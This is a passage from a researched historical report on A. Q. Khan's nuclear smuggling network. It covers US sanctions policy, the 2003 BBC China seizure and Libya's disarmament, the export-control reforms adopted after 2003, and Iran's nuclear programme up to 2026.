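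A request in the 1980s is more plausible, because by then the United States was watching Kahuta closely and did not want a quarrel with Pakistan. But Lubbers's account is vague. He said he had thought at the time that Washington had the final say on the prosecution, which could mean an explicit request or only his own assumption. An MP in the 2006 debate cited press reports that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and took this to mean he need not prosecute.

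Donner had told parliament that the files contained no sign of American influence. The criminal file had disappeared, probably in a routine clear-out in the 1990s, though Donner said contacts with foreign intelligence services would not have been recorded in it anyway. Lubbers is a well-placed witness, but nobody has produced a document that supports his account.

### Afghanistan and the American sanctions laws

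The evidence that Washington put other aims first is much better, because American officials wrote it down. The Symington amendment of 1976 barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Jimmy Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under this law in April 1979, after American intelligence learnt of Kahuta. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons and money to the Afghan resistance. On 26 December Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to him that "our security policy toward Pakistan cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy", according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?*.

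The Reagan administration acted on that advice. In 1981 it persuaded Congress to waive the sanctions for six years and approve $3.2 billion in economic and military aid. Congress passed two more laws in 1985. The Pressler amendment required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The Solarz amendment cut off aid to any government that tried, directly or through agents, to buy goods for nuclear weapons illegally in the United States.

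The second law was tested in July 1987, when American agents arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, and special steel for centrifuges, and for offering a customs official a bribe to get an export licence. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the argument that followed. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to stop aid until Pakistan gave up illegal buying and accepted checks on its enrichment. The State Department objected that stopping aid would weaken Reagan's position in talks with the Soviets on Afghanistan. A court convicted Pervez, and the aid continued.

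Pervez's partner, Inam ul-Haq, described in the archive as a key figure in Khan's buying network, had slipped out of the country just before the arrest. Journalists have alleged that American diplomats warned Pakistan. A few weeks later Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, reminded General Zia that the department had told Pakistan of an issue it needed to address urgently. The documents do not show how specific that warning was. Zia had promised Reagan to keep enrichment below 5 per cent, but when Armacost told him at the same meeting that uranium at Kahuta had passed 90 per cent, he laughed it off.

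The sanctions laws were also badly suited to stopping the network. Representative James Leach argued in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was almost inevitable, and he suggested a partial cut in aid instead. American officials faced the same problem with Turkey, where firms were sending electrical components to Pakistan. They protested dozens of times in private but would not acknowledge the trade officially, because they would then have had to cut military aid to a NATO ally.

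President George H. W. Bush stopped aid to Pakistan under the Pressler amendment in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. A former deputy director of the CIA later said that Pakistan had the bomb by 1987. Cutting off aid did not stop Khan, who made most of his known deliveries to Iran, North Korea and Libya after 1990. The cutoff may have come too late to show what threatening it could have achieved. But the war in Afghanistan cannot explain why Khan was not stopped in the 1990s, because for most of that decade the United States was punishing Pakistan for its nuclear programme.

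The attacks of September 2001 gave Washington a new reason for restraint. It lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions on Pakistan and began a multibillion-dollar aid programme in return for Musharraf's help against Al Qaeda. Laufer notes that in spring 2003 the State Department sanctioned Khan's laboratory for missile deals but said it had too little evidence to sanction it for nuclear ones. By then, American intelligence had been inside part of the network for about three years. The department may have been protecting Musharraf, intelligence sources or both.

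### The turn to exports

James Lawler, who led the CIA's operation against the network, accepts that the agency misjudged Khan. "We were very slow," he said in an interview reported in The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network*. The CIA took Khan's work for Pakistan seriously but did not imagine that he would start selling nuclear technology. This mistake was easy to make in the mid-1980s, when the parts Khan ordered for export could pass for spares.

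The CIA was finding out about Pakistan's bomb, but officials had not asked what else the suppliers might be used for. Intelligence collection was not poor in general. In 1984 the American ambassador in Islamabad wrote that he would sleep better if the CIA station chief's staff "did not find out so much".

Senator John Glenn warned repeatedly during the 1980s that Pakistan's technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran. He inferred this from Pakistan's circumstances and had no proof of a sale, but some reports supported him, including intelligence about a nuclear cooperation agreement between Pakistan and Iran. In the late 1980s, German intelligence investigated whether Pakistan was helping Iraq, and possibly Iran and North Korea, to melt uranium.

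According to Albright and Hinderstein, Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, but little came of their suspicions. American officials had also heard General Beg's hint about Iran in January 1990, and inspectors found the Iraqi memo in 1995. A failure of imagination can explain why analysts missed the first sales, but it hardly excuses neglecting these leads.

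Lawler blames limited resources and competing crises, and says that counter-proliferation became urgent only in the 1990s. No more than ten people at CIA headquarters worked exclusively on his operation, which he began planning in 1994. He has an obvious interest in contrasting the operation with earlier efforts, but a shortage of staff still explains the slow progress of the 1990s better than Afghanistan does. By February 2004, the CIA's director, George Tenet, was presenting the case as a success, telling an audience at Georgetown University, "We tagged the proliferators" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*).

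### Watching or arresting

An intelligence service that has found a smuggler must choose between having him arrested and watching him for longer. If he is arrested, the service loses its best source, his partners go quiet, and anyone with his drawings and supplier list can carry on. If the service waits, it may learn who the partners and customers are, but the deliveries continue. The journalists Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins think the CIA waited far too long. In a 2011 interview with Connecticut Public about their book *Fallout*, Frantz said the agency was so obsessed with gathering information that it let the trade spread, and that it could have stopped Khan "in his tracks" in the 1970s.

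The case for arresting Khan in 1975 is strong, even if the CIA was not to blame for the failure to do so. He had no network of his own yet, so there was little to gain by watching him. An arrest would not have recovered the papers he had already passed on, and Pakistan had a centrifuge project without him. But it would have deprived Pakistan of the man who took over that project in 1976 and knew Urenco's suppliers personally.

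Later the choice was less simple, because no foreign police force could arrest Khan in Pakistan. Governments would have had to expose him publicly, catch him abroad or go after his suppliers. The CIA also set up front companies that sold faulty equipment to secret nuclear programmes, so it could do damage while it kept watching. The table lists each missed chance and what the network bought or delivered before the next one.

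| Missed chance | What officials knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1975 | The Dutch suspected Khan of gathering centrifuge secrets | Khan left with blueprints and nearly 100 suppliers' details; Pakistan bought Dutch tubes and British inverters and began enriching uranium in 1978 |
| 1986, when the Dutch closed their case | Khan was enriching uranium for Pakistan's bomb | Iran received drawings and P-1 parts from 1987; Libya received its first P-1 parts in January 1991 |
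| Early 1990s | Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran | Iran received 500 sets of P-1 parts and the P-2 drawings; Libya received 20 P-1 machines and parts for 200 more; North Korea probably received its first centrifuges |
| 2000 | American intelligence had partly penetrated the network | Libya received uranium gas, plans for a Chinese bomb and large quantities of P-2 parts |

Waiting after 2000 let the most hardware through, but Libya never got a plant running and later gave up the equipment. The delay in the early 1990s did more lasting damage. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran probably could not have enriched uranium with centrifuges without the network's help, and much of that help arrived after Western agencies had become suspicious. The agencies gained little from waiting in those years because nobody was yet using the time to infiltrate the network.

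Governments knew about Khan's purchases for Pakistan from 1978 and had good grounds to suspect his exports from the early 1990s. The main failure in both cases was that they did not follow up on what they knew, or chose not to act on it. His exports went largely undetected only from about 1987 until the early 1990s. Better intelligence in those years might have exposed the first sales to Iran, though Washington would still have had reasons to protect Pakistan.

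## How did the seizure of the BBC China expose the network?

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated Khan's network by about 2000, but the network kept trading for another three years. The CIA wanted to identify every branch before it acted. Much of what it knew also came from informants and stolen papers, which it could not easily show to anyone without endangering its sources. In October 2003 the United States and its allies seized centrifuge parts from the BBC China, which was bound for Libya. The seizure gave them evidence they could use more safely.

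### Inside the network

George Tenet, the CIA's director, kept the operation so secret that he often briefed only the president on it. The fullest account is *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017). William Tobey, who had served on President Bush's National Security Council staff, interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials. For the early stages, he relies heavily on Tenet's memoir.

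James Lawler's team at the CIA worked with MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. In Spyscape's *Special Relationships, Part 3*, Lawler says the two countries had perhaps not cooperated so closely since the Second World War. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the chapter on Libya in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), identifies Urs Tinner, the production supervisor at SCOPE in Malaysia, as one of the agencies' informants. It also reports that American intelligence recorded Khan in Casablanca in February 2002 as he discussed centrifuges with Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's secret nuclear programme. The two services had identified Libya as one of Khan's customers by about the beginning of 2002. A year later they briefed Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair.

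### The diversion to Taranto

In August 2003 five containers of centrifuge parts left Malaysia by sea. According to a press account summarised in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, spy satellites followed them to Dubai, where the network relabelled them as used machinery and put them on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. This was the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment, as RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) points out, and nobody had stopped the first three.

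It is unclear how much warning the intelligence services had. According to *From the Shores of Tripoli*, the Americans had been tracking the BBC China for nearly a year. But officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* said they had discovered the cargo only in late September. Perhaps the services had followed the supply route since the first Malaysian shipment in December 2002 and found out late which ship would carry this cargo.

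The United States needed help from Germany, where the ship's owners were based, and from Italy, which had a suitable port. The German shipping company cooperated. Soon after the BBC China passed through the Suez Canal, less than two days from Libya, it changed course for Taranto in southern Italy. An American warship escorted it there, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). Tobey dates these events to 3 October and RUSI dates the stop at Taranto to 4 October. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the five containers they wanted. American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse, and the ship sailed on to Libya.

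The ship's papers described the cargo as "used machine parts". Later accounts tended to exaggerate its size and value. ETV Bharat reports that Lawler spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of nuclear components, but the Malaysian police counted roughly 25,000. American officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, several times the price the police gave for SCOPE's whole order. Without rotors, Libya could not have built a single centrifuge from the cargo, so it mattered more as evidence than as hardware.

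### Showing the evidence to Pakistan

Bush and Tenet expected the seizure to alert Khan, so they went to Musharraf first. On 24 September 2003, Bush met Musharraf in New York during the United Nations General Assembly and asked him to see Tenet the next morning. Tenet told Musharraf that Khan had stolen Pakistan's secrets and sold them to the highest bidders, and showed him blueprints and drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. The Americans thought Musharraf would find it easier to move against a national hero for treason than for proliferation. Tenet suggested how the two countries might investigate together, but Musharraf thanked him and said he would take care of it.

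Three days after the seizure, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, took stronger evidence to Islamabad. The containers may have been part of that evidence, but they cannot have been what first convinced Musharraf. Musharraf took no public action against Khan for four months after the confrontation with Pakistan's leaders, so it is hard to accept Lawler's view, reported by Rediff, that the confrontation was the turning point of the whole operation.

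### Showing the evidence to Libya

The seizure made more difference in Libya, where secret talks had been going on for more than six months. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, and Musa Kusa, the head of Libya's external intelligence service, contacted MI6. They used an existing channel for discussing Libya's part in the 1988 airliner bombing over Lockerbie, Scotland, and said they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons programmes.

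Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met the Libyans in April, May and August. The Libyans wanted concessions first, but Bush would offer nothing until his officials could verify that Libya's weapons programmes were gone. In early September Gaddafi met Kappes and Allen. He told them he wanted to "clean the file", but angrily denied having any banned weapons. He would not accept inspections, though he thought technical experts might make "visits", for which nobody set a date.

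On 7 October Allen told Kusa what had happened to the ship. The Libyans replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. This may have been true of the order, which was at least a year old, but the parts had left Malaysia only in August. Libya then agreed to let American and British experts visit, and they arrived on 19 October.

RUSI argues that the cargo let the two governments show how much they knew without revealing some of their sources and methods. A customs tip might have led to a search at a port, whereas drawings from Khan's own files could only have come from somebody close to him. Still, the CIA warned Tinner and other informants before the seizure that Khan would probably suspect a mole, and officials accepted that they might lose their best sources.

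The seizure was also useful because the Americans kept quiet about it. John Bolton, the senior State Department official for arms control, knew about the ship but not about the talks, and he planned a press conference, but Tenet stopped him. Saif al-Islam later said that the Americans' silence had reassured his father, who feared that they were looking for an excuse to attack.

Even after the containers were seized, Libya hid much of its nuclear programme during the October visit, though it disclosed a good deal about its missiles and chemical weapons. On 20 November, at a hotel in the English countryside, Kappes gave Kusa a disc with the recording of Khan and Matuq, revealing one of the CIA's methods after all. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted that it had been trying to build a nuclear weapon and showed the experts its uranium gas and the bomb plans it had bought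 from Khan.

The admissions also corrected the CIA's estimate of what Khan had charged Libya. Tenet recalled in his memoir that the agency believed the price was $100 million, but the Libyans answered that they had thought it was $200 million. The two usual estimates may come from this exchange.

Officials from the three countries met in London on 16 December and spent six hours agreeing on what Libya would say in public. Blair telephoned Gaddafi a day or two later to promise a positive response. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

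### Why Libya gave up its programme

Bolton later said that the seizure played a major and perhaps decisive part in Gaddafi's decision. A US congressional commission called it a critical factor in his opening the programmes to scrutiny. The sequence of events supports these assessments. *From the Shores of Tripoli* describes Gaddafi's interest as fading in the summer of 2003, when American forces were struggling in Iraq, and dates the end of the lull to the seizure. Libya had avoided a visit for months but agreed to one within days of learning that the Americans had the cargo.

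Some IAEA officials believed instead that Gaddafi himself had told the Americans about the shipment to show good faith, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004). If he had, his officials would not have needed to explain the shipment away on 7 October. The story of that meeting comes mainly from American and British officials, who had an interest in crediting their own intelligence services. But Tinner's position at the factory is a simpler explanation of how those services found the ship.

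Others give most of the credit to sanctions and diplomacy. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that Gaddafi had come to need Western contracts and markets more than the weapons. In 2003 Libya's unemployment rate was 25 per cent, and the country produced half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. A senior Libyan official later said that Libya had offered to give up its nuclear programme even before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992.

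American diplomacy also made a deal easier. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie case from the dispute over Libya's weapons programmes, since each had blocked progress on the other. UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, while American sanctions would stay until it gave up the programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks with Washington and London began the next month. This diplomacy explains well why Gaddafi wanted an agreement, but not why he confessed in December 2003, because Libya had lived under American sanctions since the 1980s and had placed its largest orders with Khan while the talks were possible.

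Members of the Bush administration preferred to credit the Iraq war. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Gaddafi decided to come clean once Bush had shown how dangerous it was to do otherwise (The Washington Times (2004)). Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But Libya had admitted its nuclear weapons programme before the capture. According to Pauly, the capture nearly ruined the agreement, because Gaddafi feared he would be next and asked to postpone the announcement. Blair's telephone call was meant to calm him.

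The threat of war may still have led Libya to negotiate. Miller reports in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove* that Saif al-Islam was already looking for a back channel in 2002, but Bush was threatening Iraq by then. Kappes thought the speed of the American victory in Afghanistan had deeply impressed the Libyans.

Pauly replies that threats alone had made Libya more determined. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush warned Gaddafi through the Algerian president to get rid of his weapons, and Libya responded by expanding its programme. Pauly explains this by what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which a government will not give in to a threat, however credible, if it expects punishment anyway. Gaddafi feared that the Americans would use a confession as grounds for an attack. Each time they showed him what they already knew and did not attack, confessing became less risky. This explanation closely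 fits the events of October and November, but some of the evidence comes from Saif al-Islam and the negotiators, who all had reason to prefer a story about trust to one about fear.

Libya's change of policy therefore began before the seizure, but the seizure probably did more than speed it up. In September Gaddafi was negotiating while centrifuge parts were still on their way to him, and in October his officials were more willing to discuss missiles and chemical weapons than enrichment. Without the containers and the recording, Libya might have given up the weapons it valued less and kept its nuclear programme hidden.

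### Was it a Proliferation Security Initiative operation?

When the seizure became public, American officials called it the first success of the Proliferation Security Initiative. Bush had launched the initiative in May 2003 as a voluntary arrangement for stopping weapons-related shipments. Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, said in February 2004 that it had "already proven its worth" by stopping the parts.

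John Wolf, the State Department's assistant secretary for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, contradicted this in 2005. He told Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was separate from the initiative and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "in the spirit of" the initiative but not part of it. Tenet agreed, writing that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with that program". Rice repeated the stronger claim and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea, but days later she retreated to calling the initiative a "framework for action".

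Kappes gave the initiative more credit, saying it was the reason the allies could bring the ship into port. Tobey thinks the allies would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that having Germany and Italy as members made this easier. Wolf and Tenet have the better case, because the initiative gave governments no new legal powers and German authorities had intercepted the aluminium tubes on their way to North Korea in April 2003, a month before it existed. In 2006, Bolton's former colleague Robert Joseph was still citing the ship as an example of the initiative's work, according to the Arms Control Association.

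### Khan's confession

An inquiry unrelated to the ship also put Khan in danger. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors went there in February 2003 and later found the traces of highly enriched uranium that pointed to Pakistan. In September 2003 the agency's board asked all countries to help it find out where Iran's centrifuge equipment had come from. Albright and Hinderstein explain that "all countries" was diplomatic code for Pakistan.

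This inquiry would probably have exposed some of Khan's past, but more slowly. Pakistan did not have to let inspectors in. Iran's known deliveries were several years old, so its papers could have revealed those sales without leading inspectors to the workshops filling Libya's order. Libya had current suppliers, unopened boxes and a bomb design, and after 19 December it was willing to show them to inspectors.

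American officials confirmed the seizure on 31 December, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. They would not name the seller and insisted that the shipment had not come from Pakistan. The parts had come from Malaysia, but the denial hid Khan's role. The officials also said that Libya's nuclear ambitions had surprised Washington. But the CIA had known about Libya's dealings with Khan for nearly two years, though some of the officials may not have been told.

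Early in 2004 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, telephoned Musharraf and, by his own account, told him, "We know so much about this that we're going to go public with it". He gave Musharraf a few weeks to deal with Khan first, and Pakistan soon took Khan into custody. On 4 February Khan confessed on television and took all the blame. Musharraf granted him a conditional pardon the next day, but Khan remained under house arrest. In a speech later that month, quoted by Kerr, Bush named Iran, Libya and North Korea as the network's customers. Pakistan detained many other people but had prosecuted none of them by early 2005.

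Musharraf had seen strong evidence in September but acted against Khan only when the Americans were about to publish it. The seizure therefore led to Khan's downfall indirectly, by helping to get Libya to make a confession that Pakistan could not keep private.

### The missed container

The search at Taranto missed a container of P-2 parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans reported it to the IAEA, which told its board that the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the ship's cargo. The IAEA did not name the country it came from. Mail & Guardian reported that the parts came from Malaysia. An expert familiar with the inquiry told Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, that workshops in Turkey had assembled the parts and sent them through Dubai.

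Turkey is the more likely origin. The expert was describing these parts, and Turkish workshops were assembling motors and electrical equipment for the same order. The Malaysian version may come from confusing the missed container with the five that the Americans took. The container's route is also unclear. IAEA officials said it had been on the BBC China, according to the Arms Control Association, but the ship was less than two days from Libya in early October. Either the container travelled on by another route or it sat somewhere for five months.

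The publicity also warned Khan's suppliers. After Libya's announcement, Gerhard Wisser and Johan Meyer, the engineers behind the South African part of the order, exchanged text messages that Arms Control Wonk's *Urs Tinner* (2006) reproduces. One message read, "They fed us to the dogs," and the other, "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all." The bird was evidently the piping system that Meyer's firm had built, but the police found it intact in September 2004.

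Other members of the network may have been more thorough, but it is hard to blame publicity alone. The missing containers would have alerted Khan's partners anyway. Tinner took the computer disk from the Malaysian factory in October 2003, while the seizure was still secret. The police also moved slowly. Malaysia arrested Tahir only in May 2004, and the raid on Meyer's factory came even later.

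## Did the controls adopted after 2003 end covert nuclear buying?

The controls adopted after 2003 did not end covert nuclear buying. Iran, North Korea and Pakistan kept buying parts abroad for their own programmes, although nobody has found another network that offered customers a whole enrichment plant and a bomb design. Governments aimed most of the new measures at weaknesses that the Libyan order had exposed, such as workshops in countries with few export laws and a free port where officials hardly checked cargo.

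### Traffickers and countries without export laws

Malaysia held Tahir, a Dubai businessman, under an internal security law rather than an export law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also of little use against him, because it binds only governments.

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to deal with private traffickers and with countries that had no export laws. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state, including those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan. The resolution bars states from helping non-state actors obtain or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, states must also make such activity a crime. They must also control exports and transshipment, which means sending goods through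 a third country.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of any state. The ban on traffickers would have covered all of Khan's sales if he acted alone, but not the deal with North Korea if Pakistan's rulers had lawfully approved it. Even then, Pakistan would have had a duty to control its exports.

By October 2025, 185 states had reported to the 1540 Committee (2025), which monitors the resolution, and eight had never done so. Only 39 had submitted voluntary action plans. These figures are weak evidence of enforcement, because governments can report steps they only intend to take. Better evidence is that two countries Khan's partners used have since passed export control laws, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. But the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a 2026 statement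 to the Security Council, still called for stronger export and transshipment controls and better enforcement.

The 1540 Committee cannot inspect or punish anyone, and it works by consensus. In 2025 it failed to agree on a programme of work. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* (2025), the United States accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from training events and conferences. The United States also accused China of blocking the programme with false claims about how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge, and Russia said that oversight was not the committee's job.

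Pakistan's delegate told the same meeting that export control groups must avoid "cartelization" and should not be exclusive clubs. Pakistan has an obvious interest in easier access to technology, but governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group have no say in its control lists and may be slow to enforce them.

The committee did agree on a programme for 2026 and has published its first guide to national export controls, 21 years after the resolution. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, calls the guide a key milestone. But in March the committee had only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the council's work. It also had no chair for the year, so the United States, which held the council's presidency that month, gave the annual briefing.

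The vacancy appears to be part of a wider dispute. In The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026), an International Crisis Group analyst said that Russia, with implicit support from China, was retaliating for the council's 2025 decision to reimpose sanctions on Iran. The committee must complete a full review of the resolution by December 2027.

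### Unlisted goods

The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept its 1992 dual-use list narrow, so a buyer could still look for a similar item just outside it. In 2004 the group added a catch-all control to its guidelines, with members agreeing to require a licence for an unlisted item if it is, or may be, meant for a nuclear weapons programme. A government can tell a company that a particular order needs a licence, and a company that already knows an item is meant for such a programme must report it. Some members had introduced similar rules years earlier.

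A catch-all control would have helped Britain in 1978, when officials at first had no legal way to stop Emerson from selling inverters to Pakistan. They could have required a licence for sales to that one customer and refused it, instead of amending the general rules several times.

The rule would have done much less to stop SCOPE. It works only if somebody knows or suspects the true use, and SCOPE's managers said they had believed Tahir's story about oil and gas. Malaysia also did not belong to the suppliers' group, and even members decide for themselves how closely to check an order for an ordinary pump or sensor.

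### Goods in transit

Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Governments that endorse it promise to search suspicious ships under their own flags or in their ports and waters, and to consider letting other governments board their ships. NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* describes it as a partnership with no treaty, organisation or permanent staff. A joint statement from the Proliferation Security Initiative (2023) confirms that members act only within their existing legal powers and international law.

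The Proliferation Security Initiative began with 11 states. NTI counts 112 members, while AIDN, an Australian defence industry body, counts 116. The initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) does not include China, which leaves a large gap for goods made in China or carried through it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits the initiative with three well-known successes. One is the interception of the BBC China, which Wolf and Tenet said was not the initiative's work. The other two involved missile technology rather than enrichment equipment. Four members stopped a shipment to Syria in 2007, and the US Navy forced a Belize-flagged ship carrying North Korean technology to turn back in June 2011. Governments often keep seizures secret, as they did at Taranto, so the initiative has probably done more than the well-known cases show.

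Members also hold joint exercises, including one at sea that Japan hosted in December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2025). But exercises cannot replace intelligence about what is in a container. The search at Taranto missed a container even though there were informants inside Khan's network.

### Undeclared sites

Iran and Libya had safeguards agreements with the IAEA while they were secretly buying from Khan. Under such agreements, inspectors mainly check the material and plants a state has declared. A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must also report activities such as making centrifuge components and exporting nuclear equipment, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take samples there.

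The protocol is older than the other reforms. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997 in response to Iraq's hidden programme, and Khan's exposure gave governments another reason to adopt it. About 140 states now have one in force, but joining is voluntary. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied it provisionally until 2006, and again from 2016 under its nuclear agreement with six world powers.

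Using that access, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared as nuclear sites. In June 2025 the IAEA's board noted the agency's conclusion that undeclared locations had been part of a structured secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran replied that the agency was relying on documents forged by Israel.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and had the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment removed in June 2022, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). By September 2025 the IAEA had lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made and still held, and said it could not restore this knowledge. Even if inspectors returned to every known plant, they could not rule out that Iran had parts for another one stored elsewhere.

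Iran also refuses to apply modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. The older rule lets a state wait until shortly before nuclear material arrives, so it can finish most of an enrichment plant before inspectors know about the plant.

The protocol never applied in Syria. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria refused to cooperate fully for more than 17 years. Its new government gave the agency access in June 2025, after Bashar al-Assad fell. The protocol makes sites harder to hide in countries that accept it, but a government that wants to hide one can decline to join or, like Iran, stop complying.

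### Pakistan's own law

Pakistan already had export rules when Khan confessed, but they contradicted one another. An order of July 1998 banned all exports of nuclear material, while later orders explained how to get a licence for such exports. The rules also exempted the defence ministry, and according to Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*, an official of the Export Promotion Bureau could waive them for any company, apparently without review.

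Pakistan's parliament passed a new law in September 2004, after the government took advice from the United States and Japan. It covers goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. Exporters need licences and must keep records, and an oversight board supervises the system. Offenders face up to 14 years in prison, the loss of their property and a fine of 5 million rupees, then about $86,500. The foreign minister said the law would not apply to earlier offences, so it did not affect Khan. He died in 2021 without standing trial in Pakistan.

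Lin observes that Khan does not seem to have used the old loopholes, because he had so little supervision that he didn't need them. Better licensing would therefore have stopped him only if customs officers and the army had been willing to enforce it against him. The new law clearly requires them to do so, and Pakistan has had no known case like Khan's since. But the law covers only exports, not the parts Pakistan buys for itself.

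### Buying for their own programmes

In 2023, RUSI found no proliferation network quite like Khan's in the previous 20 years. Iran and North Korea had instead relied heavily on their own secret buying, using methods that Khan had developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Those methods had changed little, as two American criminal cases show.

In January 2016 a court in Boston sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, to nine years in prison. He had pleaded guilty to helping send Iran pressure sensors made by an American company and useful in centrifuge plants. More than 1,000 sensors went through China. His associates had obtained export licences by naming false end users. The sensors were controlled and the exporters had licences, so the weakness was in checking who would really receive them.

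In the other case, the US Justice Department announced charges in January 2020 against five men accused of running a front company in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, called Business World. Prosecutors alleged that it bought American goods for Pakistan's atomic energy commission and a military research organisation while hiding the real buyers. The indictment lists 38 exports from 29 American companies, none of which was accused of knowing who the real buyers were. If the allegations are true, the men bought goods much as Khan's agents did in the 1970s, by spreading small orders over many firms.

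States can now more easily do without a seller like Khan. RUSI points out that more information about enrichment is public and more manufacturers can make high-quality dual-use parts. Iran's experience supports this. The country began with the network's drawings and samples and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models over four generations.

Outsiders have also lost one of their best sources on North Korea's purchases. The UN panel of experts that investigated breaches of sanctions on the country closed in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a team to continue the work. The team can publish what its members know, but it does not speak for the Security Council, so countries can more easily ignore its findings.

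### Iran in late 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors don't know what Iran has left. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon, but the IAEA had said that it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

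The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began. Weapon grade is about 90 per cent, and going from 60 to 90 takes little further work. By the IAEA's measure, the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to since the bombing began, and Iran has not told them what happened to it.

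The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran for their safety by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, the two sides agreed in Cairo on steps towards new inspections. Iran did not supply the reports it had promised, and it declared the agreement dead after the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Satellite pictures described in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* later showed repairs at Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. In October US Vice President JD Vance said Iran had to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity before the war could end. Iran's known enrichment plants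 no longer worked, and he did not make clear what such a cut would involve.

An Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan may have escaped the bombing, or may never have held any centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers hit. But Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting in November that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

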